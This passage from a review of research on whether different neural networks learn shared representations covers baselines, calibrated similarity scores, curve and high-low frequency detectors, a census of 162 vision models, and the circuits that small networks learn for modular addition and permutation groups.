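Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration may have removed the global trend. The threshold for a maximum over layers is close to the highest chance level of any pair of layers, which need not be the pair with the best real score. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.20, and a large model has a best score of 0.45 and a threshold of 0.35. Their calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.15, so the large model looks less aligned, even if its best score came from a pair of layers whose own chance level was only 0.20.

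They tested this on four families of language models. Calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ, from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1, and from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA. For Pythia, where the raw scores rose faster than the threshold, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When they used the middle or last layer instead of the best one, calibrated CKA trended in the same direction as the raw score in every family. They conclude that global convergence "remains open".

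That seems right, though their own evidence is also fragile. The study includes only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. On LLaMA-1, calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, though Shi and colleagues had predicted it wouldn't. Both CKA and neighbour overlap can also depend on how the data is prepared, which has nothing to do with chance. For the middle layers of BLOOMZ, their trends were 0.70 and 0.84 when the researchers clipped extreme activations, as Huh and colleagues had, and −1.00 and −0.92 when they didn't.

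Koepke and colleagues question how meaningful the surviving agreement on neighbours is. Among 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may include almost anything with wheels, because there are few better candidates. In a collection of 15 million, a vision model can find cars in the same pose, while a language model can find captions naming the same make. When they enlarged the collection to that size, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The overlap between vision and language models was stable when the number of neighbours compared was kept at 1% of the collection. Shi and colleagues accept these measurements and attribute the fall at least partly to the finer comparison. On either account, vision and language models agree mainly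 on coarse distinctions, and Koepke and colleagues see no sign that they are converging on fine ones.

Koepke and colleagues also tested newer language models on the original small collection. The old trend partly continued for two measures of ability that are close to next-word prediction. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, agreement with DINOv2 levelled off, and the extended trend line predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than their average did.

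*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that agreement does extend beyond local neighbourhoods. Its evidence comes from spanning trees, which connect all the inputs with the smallest total length of links. But such a tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those shared by vision and language models. The remaining links agreed more often than expected by chance, but without a reliable trend.

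*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", while acknowledging that researchers disagree about what the representations converge to. The studies above are strong evidence that models agree more than unrelated ones would, but they leave much more doubt about whether agreement keeps growing and how detailed it will become.

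### What other baselines rule out

A shuffle tests whether two networks' responses are related at all, but it can't show that either network learned anything. If most photographs of ships in a collection have blue backgrounds, two networks that detect only colour would group the ships together and easily beat the shuffled score. Ruling this out requires other baselines, which differ in what they hold fixed.

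| Baseline | What it holds fixed | What a higher score rules out | What could still explain the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | The number of directions and the width of the layer | Coincidence among directions spread evenly through the space | The overall shape of the activations |
| Shuffled inputs | Each network's activations | Coincidence caused by width, sample size or the shape of the activations | Similarities already present in the inputs |
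| Raw pixels | The inputs | Agreement no greater than a comparison of the pixels would produce | Processing that the architecture does without training |
| Untrained networks | The inputs and the architecture | Agreement that random weights would also produce | Quirks of shared training data or labels |

Random vectors are usually too weak a baseline for measuring agreement between networks. In McCann's study of rotated transformers, the match between networks would have looked far more impressive against random vectors than it did against noise with the same averages and correlations as the activations.

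For an untrained control, researchers give the same networks random weights, run them on the same inputs and repeat the analysis. A wide layer of random weights roughly preserves the similarities between its inputs, with typical errors in the cosine of about 1/√d for d neurons, or 0.03 for 1,000. Two untrained layers can therefore agree because both preserve the similarities between the original pixels. Gröger and colleagues compared unrelated random networks on the same inputs and found a calibrated CKA of zero, but those inputs were random noise, so the result does not show that untrained networks would score zero on photographs.

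The control is especially important for sparse autoencoders, which can find apparently meaningful directions even in untrained networks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) states its main finding in its title. These metrics typically test whether a short description of a feature predicts where it is active. If features from random transformers score as well, a good score doesn't show that training produced the feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also examines whether these methods beat random baselines. For universality, the relevant comparison is between the share of features that match across two trained networks and the share that match across two untrained ones.

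### The ceiling on agreement

A method's agreement with itself on one network limits the agreement it can find between two, so ignoring this limit understates how much the networks agree. Suppose 35% of sparse-autoencoder features match between two networks, 5% would match by chance, and 70% match when the method runs twice on the same network. The two networks then reach (35 − 5) / (70 − 5), or 46%, of the above-chance agreement that the method could have detected. If the limit were assumed to be 100%, the figure would be 32%.

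This correction assumes that the method misses features at random. But it may find prominent features every time and rare ones only occasionally, and prominent features may also be the most likely to recur in other networks. A safer approach is to keep only the features that appear in both runs on the same network, then count how many of them also appear in the other network.

CKA has no random component, so comparing a network's activations with themselves always gives 1. Comparing two different networks gives a more useful ceiling. Koepke and colleagues compared agreement between vision and language models with agreement between models of the same kind. Under CKA, agreement between vision and language models was 83% to 92% of the agreement between two vision models. Under a measure that ranks all the distances between inputs, it was only 51% to 58%. The results differ because a few broad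 directions dominate CKA. Agreement rose with caption length but stalled at 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the text doesn't explain the whole gap.

The right ceiling depends on the question. Agreement between two vision models is a sensible ceiling for a study that compares vision models with language models, but using it in a study of whether vision models share features would be circular, because that agreement is what the study is trying to measure.

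### Selection effects

A chance level is correct only if it accounts for how researchers chose what to report. If they reported the best layer, this is the easiest choice to account for, because a program can repeat the selection for every shuffle. Researchers can also fix the layers in advance, or choose them using half of the inputs and report the score on the other half.

Choices based on human judgement are harder for a program to repeat. The curve detectors that Olah and colleagues found in several image networks are easy for people to recognise, and such features may be unusually likely to recur. A network could share its 20 most recognisable features with every other network but few of its thousands of others. To test this, researchers would have to draw features at random from a whole layer, look for all of them in other networks, including those they can't interpret, and report what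 share recurs.

Stopping at the first match is also a problem, because that match may be accidental. If one candidate in 1,000 would pass for a given feature by accident, a search through 1,000 unrelated candidates has a 63% chance of finding at least one accidental match, and a search through 25,000 would find about 25. Researchers can guard against this by searching the whole list every time and running the same search in an untrained network. They should also test the best match on inputs that weren't used in the search.

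Results can also depend on how high a correlation must be to count as a match. Researchers who see the distribution of correlations first can set the threshold just below an encouraging cluster. One remedy is to plot the share of matches at every threshold, for both the actual results and the null baseline. Another is preregistration, which means recording predictions and decision rules before running the experiment. Shi and colleagues preregistered many of their tests and list the outcome of every preregistered prediction, including the failures. For example, they predicted that calibration would substantially weaken the CKA trend for Pythia, but it did not.

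Preregistration helps less if studies that find nothing are never published. If 20 teams each tested for a similarity that did not exist, with a 5% risk of a false positive, there would be a 64% chance that at least one got a false positive it could publish. A public register of planned studies would at least let readers count the unpublished ones, and journals can agree to publish a study before its results are known. The same problem arises when one paper runs many tests. Among 204 unrelated pairs of models, about ten would pass a 5% test by chance, so Gröger and colleagues adjusted their p-values for the number of pairs.

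### When a baseline is too strict

Defenders of universality can reply that strict baselines hide real but partial agreement. Calibrated scores are zero for any similarity below the threshold, so weak similarity looks the same as none. Gröger and colleagues showed that their method reliably detects a shared signal once it is strong enough, but in their simulations weak signals buried in noise also scored zero. Failing to beat the baseline is therefore not evidence that two networks share nothing.

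Untrained controls can be too strict in another way. Suppose a random network passes on information about brightness, and trained networks keep it because it helps them recognise objects. Subtracting the untrained score would discount a feature that the trained networks share and use. The agreement is real even though the control shows that it doesn't depend on training. Ablation could show whether the trained networks depend on the feature.

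Averages can also hide partial agreement. If 5% of the neurons in a layer had near-perfect counterparts in every other network and the rest matched only by chance, the average score would be barely above the baseline, even though there would be strong evidence of universality for that 5%. Testing each neuron separately would reveal them, if the threshold accounted for the number of candidates. Using more inputs can also reveal similarity that a small sample hides. By the same rough formula as before, two unrelated layers of 1,000 noisy neurons have a CKA of about 0.5 on 1,000 inputs but only 0.01 on 100,000, so real similarity is much easier to distinguish from chance in the larger sample.

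## Vision networks: features found by hand and counted across models

The *Distill* researchers based their case for universality on curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, two families of neurons they found by inspecting InceptionV1. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) explain that curves made a good test case because curve detectors are only a modest step beyond Gabor filters, whose existence hardly anyone disputes, and because researchers can easily draw artificial curves to test the detectors.

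### How InceptionV1 detects curves

A curve detector responds to a curved line or boundary at a particular angle. Olah and colleagues describe curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and respond more strongly when the colours on either side differ. Each belongs to a family whose members detect the same curve at different angles and together cover the full circle. Many other neurons use curves to detect something else, such as spirals or S-shapes, but Olah and colleagues don't count these as curve detectors.

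InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors. It is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights at every position in the picture, and the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, in this case 5 by 5. Between a simple curve detector and a full one at the same angle, the positive weights trace the curve, and the weights around them are negative or close to zero. The full detector activates strongly when short pieces of curve lie along that arc, each at roughly the right angle. Simple detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. Detectors for other angles have the same pattern of weights, rotated to match.

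Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves:

1. Starting from random noise, they adjusted an image to activate the neuron as strongly as possible, and reliably got curves. Everything they added to the noise was there because it raised the activation, so the link is causal.
2. The ImageNet photographs that activated the neuron most strongly contained curves at the expected angle. Photographs that activated it moderately generally had less perfect curves or slightly different angles.
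3. On drawings of curves with various angles, curvatures and backgrounds, the neuron was active only near its own angle. It did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
4. When they rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, its activation gradually fell and the neuron for the next angle became active.
5. The incoming weights amount to a recognisable method for detecting curves. They saw no sign of a second cause of activation, though they could not explain many of the smaller weights.
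6. Later neurons that draw on the curve detectors respond to things that involve curves, such as circles and spirals, and their weights use the curve detectors in the expected way.
7. They set all the weights of a new network by hand, following their account of the circuit, and its neurons behaved much like the originals.

Olah and colleagues distrusted correlations because curves in photographs usually come with other things, such as shading and round objects. Drawings reduce this problem because they can contain a curve and little else. The handmade network is a demanding test of the explanation, since a badly mistaken account of the weights would probably not produce working detectors. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) report in *Curve Circuits* that the handmade network's neurons approximated InceptionV1's across a range of radii and angles. Curve detectors could still occasionally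 respond to something else, but Olah and colleagues argue that any such response must be rare or weak.

### High-low frequency detectors

Few people would have guessed that the second family, high-low frequency detectors, existed. These detectors respond to high frequencies on one side and low frequencies on the other. High frequency means that brightness changes over short distances, as in fine texture, and low frequency means that it changes gradually, as in a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports fifteen of them in one early layer of InceptionV1. They often respond to a sharp object, such as a hummingbird's head, in front of a blurred background, and the next layer uses them mainly to detect object boundaries. They are not boundary detectors themselves, because they also respond to changes in texture where there is no boundary.

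A simplified version of the computation is ReLU(H₁ − H₂ + L₂ − L₁), where H and L are the amounts of high- and low-frequency content, and the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the left and right sides. If feathers fill the left side and blur fills the right, H₁ and L₂ might both be 1 and the others 0, which gives 2. If the whole picture is sharp, H₁ and H₂ are both 1 and cancel out, as do L₁ and L₂ if the whole picture is blurred. Swapping the feathers and the blur gives −2, which ReLU turns into 0, but a detector for the opposite direction would output 2.

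### Comparing the detectors across networks

Olah and colleagues showed examples of both families in four networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They had also seen both in InceptionV3, in plain convolutional networks they trained themselves, and in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of place photographs. They reported finding curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully.

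*High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports individual high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. This comparison of depths is coarse, since neighbouring layers of AlexNet are more than ten percentage points apart. The detectors' angles vary a little between networks, but together they cover the full circle in each one. The evidence is weaker for networks trained on different images. In a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places, the article reports only candidate detectors, which cover three directions.

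It also compares the weights, the test Olah and colleagues had proposed for circuits. The researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation to summarise the weights into the detectors as two weighted groups of earlier neurons, each with its own spatial pattern of positive and negative weights. In InceptionV1, one group responds to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, mostly regardless of angle. The detectors get their direction from the way one group has positive weights where the other has negative ones. AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 had the same two groups in nearly the same mirrored arrangement. InceptionV1 passes signals between the relevant layers through a small number of intermediate neurons, which might have made the two groups look neater than they were, but similar groups appeared in networks without this bottleneck.

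Part of this agreement follows from what the neurons do, since any neuron that responds to fine texture on the left and blur on the right needs information about both. But all four networks seem to build these neurons from parts that have no preferred angle, when they could have used earlier neurons that respond to changes of texture at a particular angle. This is evidence for a shared circuit, though it covers only a short stretch of each network. The method also returns two groups whenever researchers ask for two, and in the other three networks the article identifies the groups from generated images, without a numerical score or a chance baseline.

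*Curve Circuits* compares the curve detectors in InceptionV1 with those in the handmade network. The comparison supports the paper's explanation of InceptionV1, but it can't show that another trained network would learn the same weights.

The circuit for dog heads would be a harder test of universality. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other over several layers before a later neuron combines them. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could simply have detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Another network might well use that simpler method, so comparing dog-head circuits could produce evidence against universality, whereas comparing curve detectors probably would not. Their examples from other networks include only low-level features.

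### What inspection by hand leaves open

Careful inspection can establish what a neuron does and, when repeated across networks, that several contain the same kind of neuron, but it can't establish what fraction of a network's neurons are shared in this way. The fifteen high-low frequency detectors make up about 0.15% of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons. Even if every vision network has these detectors, the other 99.85% of neurons could differ from network to network.

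The examples were not chosen at random either. Both families are in early layers, where Li and colleagues had found the most matches between networks. High-low frequency detectors are a slightly better sample than curve detectors because the researchers found them while systematically describing the early layers, without looking for them specifically. But the researchers could only describe what they understood, so the selection of both families was biased towards recognisable features.

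### A census of 162 models

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner and colleagues compared whole layers, including the parts that people can't interpret. They ran 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs, twelve for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded the activations in the layer just before the output.

Neurons in different models don't correspond one to one, so the researchers compared patterns of similarity instead. For each model, they gave every pair of photographs a similarity of exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the model's responses to the two photographs and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical responses score 1, and very different ones score close to 0. They then approximated each model's table of similarities with 50 dimensions. Each photograph has a loading of zero or more on each dimension,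 and the similarity of two photographs is roughly the sum of the products of their loadings. For example, suppose two photographs load 0.8 and 0.5 on a dimension for animals, and 0 and 0.6 on one for greenness. These two dimensions add 0.8 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.4 to their similarity.

A dimension is therefore a pattern over photographs, and need not correspond to a neuron or to a direction in the activations. Because the photographs are the same for every model, Mahner and colleagues could compare dimensions directly. They paired each model's 50 dimensions one-to-one with those of every other model, scored each pair by the squared cosine between their loadings, and corrected for chance by shuffling the photographs. A dimension's universality is its average corrected score over the other 161 models.

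The 8,100 dimensions scored between 0.0003 and 0.54. When Mahner and colleagues repeated the decomposition on the same model from different random starts, the median agreement was 0.84. Taking that as a rough ceiling, the most universal dimension reached 64% of it. The true ceiling is probably lower, since dimensions would match less closely after retraining a model from scratch than after analysing the same model twice. Because the scores are averages, 0.54 could mean a close match in about half of the models or a moderate match in nearly all of them. Most models had at least one dimension in the top quarter of all scores and at least one in the bottom quarter.

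Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis on untrained networks, using the 79 distinct architectures in their collection with random weights. These networks averaged 0.047 when compared with the trained models, barely above the 0.030 for random noise. When compared with one another, they averaged 0.223, slightly higher than the 0.196 for trained models. Architecture and the photographs can therefore produce as much agreement as training does. But the low score between trained and untrained networks shows that the trained models agree on different things, which they must have learned.

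### Which models share more

Mahner and colleagues averaged each model's 50 scores and looked for design choices that would explain the differences between models.

| What differed | Models compared | Effect on average universality |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 classifiers trained on the same images | Not significant |
| Training task | 23 networks with the same architecture and training images | Large: highest for recognising objects and scenes |
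| Method of learning without labels | 10 networks with the same architecture | Not significant after correction for multiple tests |
| Training with captions, images alone or both | 9 networks trained on the same collection | Not significant |
| Smaller or larger version of ImageNet | 12 networks with matched architectures | Not significant |
| Number of parameters | 162 models | Correlation of 0.08 |
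| Accuracy on ImageNet | 101 models | Rank correlation of −0.04 |

They conclude that none of these factors alone accounts for universality. The evidence for this is good for size and accuracy but weaker for some other factors. With only nine or ten models in a comparison, even a fairly large effect might not be significant, and the confidence interval for architecture extends to 29% of the variance.

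The training task clearly mattered where the researchers could isolate it. The 23 networks were trained on tasks ranging from removing noise to classifying objects, and the type of task explained about 60% of the variance in their scores. They all scored low, with group averages between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the full set. In a separate comparison of four networks that differed only in their training images, the one trained on faces alone scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. These scores depend partly on which models are in the collection, because universality here means agreement with them. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that the collection is biased towards systems for tasks that people find useful, so a network trained for another purpose would probably score low.

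### Shared dimensions are easier to interpret

Mahner and colleagues showed people the 64 photographs with the highest loadings on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. The raters decided whether the photographs shared a concept, a visual property, both or neither. The majority chose "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal, and judged that 80% of the most universal involved a concept. For example, one dimension for prepared food scored 0.30 for universality, while one whose photographs had no apparent theme scored 0.01. Individual ratings were noisy (the typical rater agreed with the majority 67% of the time), but checks without human raters also linked universality to concepts. Dimensions the researchers could predict from the objects' names tended to be more universal, while those they could predict from simple image statistics did not.

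Curve detectors respond to a visual property, but they may not be an exception, because one would expect concepts to dominate in the layer just before the output. When Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis a tenth of the way through each model, average universality was higher, at 0.377, and raters labelled only 3% of the dimensions as purely conceptual. Shared dimensions were easier to interpret than unshared ones at every depth they tested.

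This matters for features that researchers pick by hand. Suppose a layer has 100 dimensions like the most universal ones and 100 like the least universal. A researcher who kept only the interpretable ones would keep 96 of the first kind and 22 of the second, so 81% of the collection would be widely shared, compared with half of the layer. Selecting for interpretability could have favoured curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in the same way. These detectors do recur across models, but that would be expected even if a large part of each network were unique to it.

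Shared dimensions also correspond better to biological vision. Models with higher average universality better predicted recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, in two macaques (correlation 0.74). They also better predicted which of three pictures people would call the odd one out (0.76). The pattern held within models too, so it does not only reflect some models being better overall. The more universal half of the dimensions predicted people's choices with 42% accuracy and the other half with 37%, where guessing would give 33%. For untrained networks, agreement with one another barely correlated with how well they predicted the macaque recordings (0.06), but it did correlate with how well they predicted people's choices (0.67).

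Mahner and colleagues suggest that brains and models converge because the same visual world shapes both. Human choices could also explain some of the agreement, since people selected the everyday objects in the photographs and designed most of the models' tasks. Universality increased in eight of nine models after further training to match human judgements of similarity.

### The dimensions that do not recur

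On average, dimensions that few other models share contribute as much to a model's similarities as widely shared ones. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining 49 reproduced the model's table of similarities. The correlation between this loss and the dimension's universality was 0.01 across all dimensions, with a median of 0.08 within models.

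This counts against strong universality, even in Bereska and Gavves's version, which requires only core features to recur. The unshared dimensions account for as much of the model's similarity structure as the shared ones, so they are hard to dismiss as peripheral.

The census still doesn't refute the universality hypothesis. Removing a dimension from the reconstruction leaves the model unchanged, so it doesn't show whether the model's output depends on that dimension. Some dimensions also didn't reproduce well, with agreement as low as 0.23 when the researchers repeated the decomposition on the same model. And the method can't separate features in superposition, so a dimension with no counterpart in other models may be a mixture of features that those models do have. That could also explain why raters found so many of these dimensions uninterpretable.

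Strong universality, as Chughtai and colleagues define it, applies to models trained in similar ways, but these 162 models differed in architecture, data and task. The low scores are therefore stronger evidence against the more broadly worded claim in *Zoom In* than against strong universality. Researchers could test strong universality by repeating the analysis on many networks that differ only in random seed.

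## Small networks trained on arithmetic and group tasks

For a few mathematical tasks, researchers can list every candidate feature before training, which nobody can do for photographs. They can then check which of these features each network contains and test the network on every possible input.

### Modular addition

Modular addition divides the sum of two numbers by a fixed number n and keeps the remainder. With n = 7, 3 + 5 gives 1, because 8 leaves a remainder of 1. A network trained on this task receives two numbers, a and b, and gives a score to each possible answer c. Its answer is the c with the highest score.

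One solution places the numbers on a circle. For a frequency k, the number x goes at the angle 2πkx/7, so k = 1 puts the seven numbers in their usual order and k = 2 puts them in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. The network stores the cosine and sine of each input's angle, combines them into the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b, and gives c the score 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7). A cosine is highest when its angle is a whole number of turns, which here happens only if c is the right answer. Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 give the same cosines as 3, 2 and 1, so there are only three to choose from. For a = 3 and b = 5, the scores are:

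| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 2 and k = 3 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | −0.45 | −1.80 | −2.25 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | −0.45 | −1.80 | −2.25 |
| 3 | −0.45 | −1.80 | 1.25 | −0.55 |
| 4 | −1.80 | 1.25 | −0.45 | 0.80 |
| 5 | −1.80 | 1.25 | −0.45 | 0.80 |
| 6 | −0.45 | −1.80 | 1.25 | −0.55 |

Suppose one network uses only k = 1 and another uses k = 2 and k = 3. Both use the same algorithm and give the highest score to 1, but their features are different. Over the seven numbers, a cosine of frequency 1 has zero correlation with a cosine of frequency 2 or 3, so matching features by correlation would find nothing in common between the networks. The second network also has a larger margin between its top two scores (3.20 instead of 0.75), because its two cosines both peak at the right answer but take different values at the others.

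### From addition to other groups

Nanda and colleagues had found this solution in transformers trained on addition modulo 113. Chughtai and colleagues showed that it is a special case of a method that works for any finite group. A group is a set of operations that we can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, which mathematicians call S5. We write ab for doing b and then a. Addition modulo 7 is also a group, because adding 3 and then 5 is like turning a seven-sided figure three steps and then five.

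A representation assigns a matrix (a square grid of numbers) to each operation, so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for ab. The character of an operation is the sum of the numbers on its matrix's diagonal. In modular addition, the matrix for x rotates the plane by 2πkx/n, and both numbers on its diagonal are the cosine of that angle. The score in the table is therefore a character, and each frequency k gives a different representation.

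Every finite group has finitely many irreducible representations, the ones that do not split into smaller ones. S5 has seven. One assigns the number 1 to every rearrangement, so it does not help distinguish between them. The sign representation assigns 1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices, and its character is the number of objects left in place, minus one. The remaining four use matrices of size 4 × 4, 5 × 5, 5 × 5 and 6 × 6.

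Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm, group composition via representations, has three steps:

1. Convert a and b into their matrices, ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply these to get ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, multiply ρ(ab) by the matrix that undoes c, and use the character of the result as the score.

If c = ab, applying a and b and then undoing c leaves everything where it started. The result is the identity matrix, which has the highest character. With the standard representation, the right answer scores 4 and an answer that differs from it by one swap scores 2. The sign representation can't solve the task alone, because it gives the same top score to 60 of the 120 answers, including the right one.

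### What the networks shared and what varied

Chughtai and colleagues first analysed one network trained on S5, with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its output scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the characters of the standard representation, 0.51 with those of the sign representation and zero with the rest. Of the neurons, 119 corresponded to the standard representation and seven to the sign representation, while two were never active. When the researchers removed the directions that encoded the standard representation's matrix for ab, the network's loss (the penalty that training reduces) rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, above the 4.79 expected from uniform guessing. When they instead replaced the neurons' activations with exact matrix entries, the loss fell by 70%.

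They then trained networks on seven groups: addition modulo 113 and 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the rearrangements of five objects (S5) and of six (S6), and the even rearrangements of five objects. For each group, they trained the one-hidden-layer network and a small transformer with four random seeds each. In every group, the representations that a network had learned accounted on average for at least 93% of the variation in its input and output weights. The fit was less clean for transformers that added modulo 118, where keeping only the parts that the algorithm predicts raised the loss from nearly zero to 0.25, still far better than guessing.

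The learned representations differed from seed to seed. Over 50 more seeds of the S5 network, the sign and standard representations were the most common. The other four-dimensional representation and the two five-dimensional ones appeared less often and about equally often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Most networks learned two representations, but some learned more. Transformers learned fewer than the simpler networks despite having more parameters. Networks with the same representations could learn them in different orders, although the sign representation usually came first.

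Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to prefer representations with smaller matrices, but the networks showed only a loose tendency to do so. The two four-dimensional representations of S5 are about equally complex, and the one that networks learn less often gives better scores for weights of the same total size. The researchers counted their results against strong universality because they had no rule to predict which features a network would learn.

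One weakness in the case against the strong version is the low threshold for counting a representation as learned. Its characters only needed a correlation above 0.005 with the network's scores, and a correlation of 0.005 accounts for just 0.0025% of the variation in those scores. Some of the extra representations may therefore have contributed very little.

### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) challenged the case for a shared algorithm. They trained networks on addition modulo 59 and reported two different circuits, both of which start by placing the inputs on circles.

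The Clock adds the two angles, as in the solution above. This requires multiplication, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. A transformer can multiply because its attention heads compute weights from the inputs and multiply other signals by those weights.

The Pizza takes the point halfway between a and b, which usually lies inside the circle, and doesn't multiply the inputs. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find the right line, or the pair of opposite pizza slices around it. It does this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ordinary neurons because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the angle for a + b, and the network can approximate the cosine of that angle because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

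The Pizza's scores are the Clock's multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/n)|, so they shrink as the two inputs move apart on the circle. With n = 7 and k = 1, the pairs (4, 4), (0, 1), (3, 5) and (2, 6) all sum to 1 modulo 7. A Clock gives the right answer a score of 2 each time, while a Pizza gives it 2.00, 1.80, 1.25 and 0.45. If n is even, some pairs are opposite each other, and their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which gives no information about the answer at that frequency.

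Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights they held constant. When they kept only one circle at a time in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula 75%. The network's accuracy also dropped to zero for certain differences between a and b, as expected of a Pizza, while the standard transformer's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With only its three main circles, the constant-attention network was right on 91% of inputs. It needed three more circles, which work best for the pairs that the first three handle badly, to reach 100%.

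"The Clock and the Pizza" then varied the strength of attention continuously between the two designs. Networks with weak attention mostly learned Pizzas, and those with strong attention mostly learned Clocks. The boundary was fairly sharp and moved towards stronger attention as the networks got wider. Some networks may have contained both circuits. Near the boundary, a slight change in attention strength or width was enough to change the circuit, although a difference between two designs is not by itself a counterexample to strong universality.

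A less famous result in the same paper may be a bigger problem for universality. Among transformers that solved the task, only 34% of those with one layer, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the inputs) that passed the test for circularity. Some of the others arranged the inputs along a line or a three-dimensional curve. The networks that failed did not necessarily use other algorithms, because the test was strict and a network whose main directions each mixed two frequencies would have failed it. Zhong and colleagues left most of the failing networks unexplained.

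### Cosets in permutation groups

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) disputed the original account in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. ("Grokking" refers to how such networks often learn to handle unseen inputs only long after memorising their training examples.) They repeated Chughtai and colleagues' set-up with 128 networks for S5 and 100 for S6, and concluded that the networks sorted rearrangements into classes instead of multiplying matrices.

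The classes are cosets of subgroups. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the 24 rearrangements of five objects that leave object 1 in place. Its cosets divide the whole group into equal parts. In this example, one coset contains the rearrangements that send object 1 to the first place, another contains those that send it to the second, and so on.

A typical neuron helps to test whether ab sends object 1 to place 5. First, b moves object 1 to some place. Then a moves whatever is in one particular place to place 5. So ab sends object 1 to place 5 exactly when those two places are the same. In Stander and colleagues' example, a contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron's input, depending on which place it empties into place 5, and b contributes the negative of the number for the place where it puts object 1. The two contributions cancel only if the places match. Otherwise,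 either this neuron or a partner with the opposite signs becomes active and rules out every answer that sends object 1 to place 5. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of object and place, and together they distinguish all 120 rearrangements.

More than 99% of the neurons responded more uniformly within the cosets of some subgroup than across the whole group, and most were almost perfectly constant within each coset. Removing the neurons that failed this test left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. Stander and colleagues also tested the explanation by intervening on the networks. Accuracy fell to 0% when they reversed the sign of one input's contribution, which should prevent the cancellation, but stayed at 100% when they reversed both signs, which should preserve it. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron do the work of a pair, lowered the loss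 without retraining, a result that the matrix algorithm gives no reason to expect.

The earlier evidence fits both accounts. For the standard representation, the character that Chughtai and colleagues used as a score is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus one. A network that counts shared cosets computes the same number. Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the standard matrices from the network's neurons almost exactly, but every entry of those matrices is a weighted sum of the 25 yes-or-no answers, so the same recovery would work on a network that never multiplied matrices. Stander and colleagues looked for matrix multiplication and found it only for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers.

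The disagreement affects how much the networks seem to vary. For one kind of subgroup, based on the symmetries of a pentagon, the coset neurons relied on one five-dimensional representation in some runs and a second in others. These are two features when described by representations, but Stander and colleagues counted them as the same circuit because they behave identically. Some of the variation that Chughtai and colleagues found between seeds could therefore come from the choice of description.

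### A reconciliation and a stricter test

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argued that each side had seen part of the same structure. The representation's matrices are present, but they only permute a small set of vectors in the weights, and knowing which vector goes where is equivalent to knowing the coset. For the standard representation of S5, the set contains five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. They also found sets that formed a tetrahedron for S4 and an icosahedron for the even rearrangements of five objects.

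In this account, the network has a neuron for each ordered pair of vectors, b and b′. An answer's score is the sum of −(b · Mb′) × w over all the pairs, where M is the matrix of the operation that separates that answer from the right one, and w is a weight that is never negative and is zero when b and b′ are the same vector. For the right answer, M is the identity. With five evenly spaced vectors of length 1, any two different vectors have a dot product of −1/4, so each pair adds a quarter of its weight. For a wrong answer, M moves some vectors onto others. A pair then subtracts its full weight if Mb′ equals b and otherwise still adds a quarter of it, so no wrong answer can score higher than the right one.

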